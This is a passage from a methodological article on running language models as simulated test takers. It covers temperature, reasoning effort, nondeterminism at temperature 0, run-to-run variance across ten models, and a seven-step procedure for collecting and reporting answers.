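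An evaluator can work around part of the problem when a model answers with a single token. Repeated answers at temperature 1 give an estimate of each option's probability. Raising these estimates to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the probabilities at temperature τ. Suppose 100 answers at temperature 1 contain 67 As, 24 Bs and 9 Cs. For a temperature of 0.5, the calculation gives 87%, 11% and 2%, almost the same as the exact figures for this example in the second section. The calculation can't recover an option that never came up. It also doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers, because it then sharpens the distribution of final answers, which Karan and Du showed is different from lowering the temperature.

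### Why reasoning effort is not a substitute

Many of the models without an adjustable temperature have a setting for reasoning effort instead. OpenAI describes its setting as a constraint on how much a model reasons, with levels that start at "none". Anthropic's setting controls how much effort the model puts into a response and has five levels, from "low" to "max".

Effort affects how much the model writes before it answers, and that text can change the logits of the answer, which temperature can't do. Suppose the right option of a true/false item has a logit 1 lower than the wrong option's, so the model is right 27% of the time at temperature 1. If more reasoning raised the right option's logit to 3 above the wrong option's, the model would be right 95% of the time, and its answers would vary less.

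Low effort should do the most harm on items that take some working out. It could therefore be a better way to simulate a weak student if those are also the items that weak students miss, which an evaluator would have to check against human answers.

Effort levels are also hard to compare between models, because they are names rather than quantities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a study that doesn't set the level would compare the two models at different levels without any warning. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, an evaluator can't vary temperature and effort independently, so a comparison between temperature 0 and high effort would mix the effects of both.

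### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Even when a service lets evaluators set the temperature to 0, the same prompt may produce different answers. Anthropic warned of this in its 2025 documentation, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains the cause.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Computing a language model's logits involves a great many sums like this.

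Thinking Machines attribute the varying answers to changes in how many users' requests a server processes together. The fastest way to divide up the sums depends on that number, so the same prompt can get a different answer at a busy time of day. They reject the common explanation that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the calculations that produce an answer give exactly the same result every time the server processes the same group of requests.

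To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". After Thinking Machines changed the software so that it always did the sums in the same order, all 1,000 texts were the same.

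The rounding differences are tiny, so they can change a token at temperature 0 only when the two most likely options are almost tied. But a single changed token can alter everything after it. The test counted different texts rather than mistakes. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so an evaluator who scored only that fact would have seen no variation.

Accuracy can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports differences of up to 9% for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters under greedy decoding, when only the number and type of processors and the size of the request groups changed. That small model wrote long answers in a low-precision number format, so short multiple-choice answers should vary much less. Still, some of the answers that changed between proficiency roles in the experiment by Chen and colleagues may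 have changed because the processors or request groups differed.

Fixing the order of the sums slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Evaluators who run their own models can accept the slowdown, but users of a live service can't fix the order themselves, so they have to repeat their requests even at temperature 0.

### One hundred runs of ten models

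Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, show how misleading a single run can be. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 13 engineering requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, and asked them to find faults such as ambiguity or missing information. Experts had found 30 faults. Each model did the task 100 times, at temperature 0.7 if it accepted one and at its default setting if not. These are the shares of the faults that six of the models found:

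| Model | Median | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 17% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 20% | 63% |

An evaluator who ran the test once could have reported that Claude Opus 4.7 finds 4 of the 30 faults or that it finds 15. The standard deviation between runs was about 8 percentage points. If the model had found each fault independently with a probability of one third, the standard deviation would have been 8.6 points, so the spread is about what chance alone would produce on such a short test.

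Shefa and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to be less predictable. Part of the difference arises because a model that finds almost nothing produces results that can't vary much. The models' sampling settings also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 varied the most of the five Claude models, but it was also one of the models that could not run at a temperature of 0.7.

They also ran GPT-5.4 100 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1. Its errors changed only modestly and did not steadily increase or decrease with temperature. This agrees with most earlier experiments on average accuracy in that range. However, the requests went through OpenRouter, so the similar results could also mean that the gateway never passed the temperature setting to the model. A separate check that the setting works would rule this out.

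More repeats would not make up for the small number of faults. Claude Opus 4.7 missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, but the published rates imply that there was only one. Noise also depended on the test. On a second set of 20 requirements, the standard deviation for GPT-5.4 fell from 8.6 points to 2.1.

The paper discloses its prompt, the models' release dates, the number of runs, the gateway and the rule for choosing temperatures. Thinking Machines also gives the exact model version, prompt, temperature, answer length and number of repeats. Detailed results also let readers catch mistakes. In their abstract, Shefa and colleagues say the best Anthropic model found 47% of the faults, but in their results GPT-5 found 47% and the best Anthropic model found 33%.

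### Models that change or disappear

One of the ten models was no longer generally available when the paper came out in September 2026. Anthropic had retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, a year after its release, and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30. Researchers can apply for continued access to Opus 4.1, but nobody else can repeat the experiment with it.

A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated. The watermark may be missing when a request sets a non-default temperature, so an evaluator who compares temperatures 0.5 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6 may also be comparing text without a watermark to text with one. Text watermarks commonly work by slightly changing which tokens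 a model picks, and if this one does, it could affect the comparison. Anthropic announced this change, but an evaluator could detect an unannounced one only from the answers.

A new version of a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stops Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but Anthropic found that it does not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Reasoning counts towards the limit on answer length, so a request with a low limit can run out of tokens before the model answers. A scoring program would probably mark the blank answer wrong, which would make the new model look less able than the old one.

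### A procedure for collecting and reporting answers

An evaluator can catch most of these problems by planning the response pool before collecting it. The steps below use the example of a 100-item mathematics test and the roles of student, teacher and engineer.

1. Name the population that the pool stands for. It could be one model at one setting, one model across many prompts, language models in general, or a group of people. This guards against counting repeats as extra test takers, the error that the design effect measures. Lin's validity workflow then determines whether to count prompts or models. Repeats can't stand in for people either. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, asking the same personas again added variation worth only 12% of the differences that remain among real people after accounting for their profiles.

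2. Check that the settings work, and record them. An evaluator can ask for the name of a random city 50 times at the lowest temperature and 50 times at the highest. If the answers are equally varied, the service is probably ignoring the setting. The record should include the full prompts, the exact model version, the gateway, the dates, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the limit on answer length.

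3. Cross every role with every temperature. If the student answers only at temperature 1 and the teacher only at 0, nobody can tell whether the role or the temperature caused a difference. On a model with a fixed temperature, the evaluator should report that one temperature and not fill the gap with levels of reasoning effort.

4. Include control paraphrases, and reword each role as well, so that an effect of wording doesn't pass for an effect of the role. With three wordings each of the neutral prompt and the three roles, the example has 12 prompts and, at two temperatures, 24 settings.

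5. Repeat every setting, including those at temperature 0, to measure chance. Ten repeats of the example would produce 24,000 answers per model. If the standard deviation between runs were 8 points, as for Claude Opus 4.7 above, two settings with ten runs each would have to differ by about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The evaluator should also run the settings in random order. Otherwise, a busy server or a change to the service halfway through could look like an effect of the role.

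6. Report each setting before pooling. The report should give the average score, the spread between repeats, and the numbers of refusals, blanks and unreadable answers, along with the results for each item. A pooled average can hide a role that helps on some items and harms on others, or a setting in which the model mostly failed to answer in the right format.

7. Retest after a few weeks, and before the provider retires the model. This shows whether a role's effect lasts and whether the service has changed. It helps to run an open model with stored parameters both times, using software that fixes the order of the sums. If its answers and scores stay the same while those of the live model shift by more than the spread between repeats, the cause is probably the service and not the evaluator's own prompts or scoring program.
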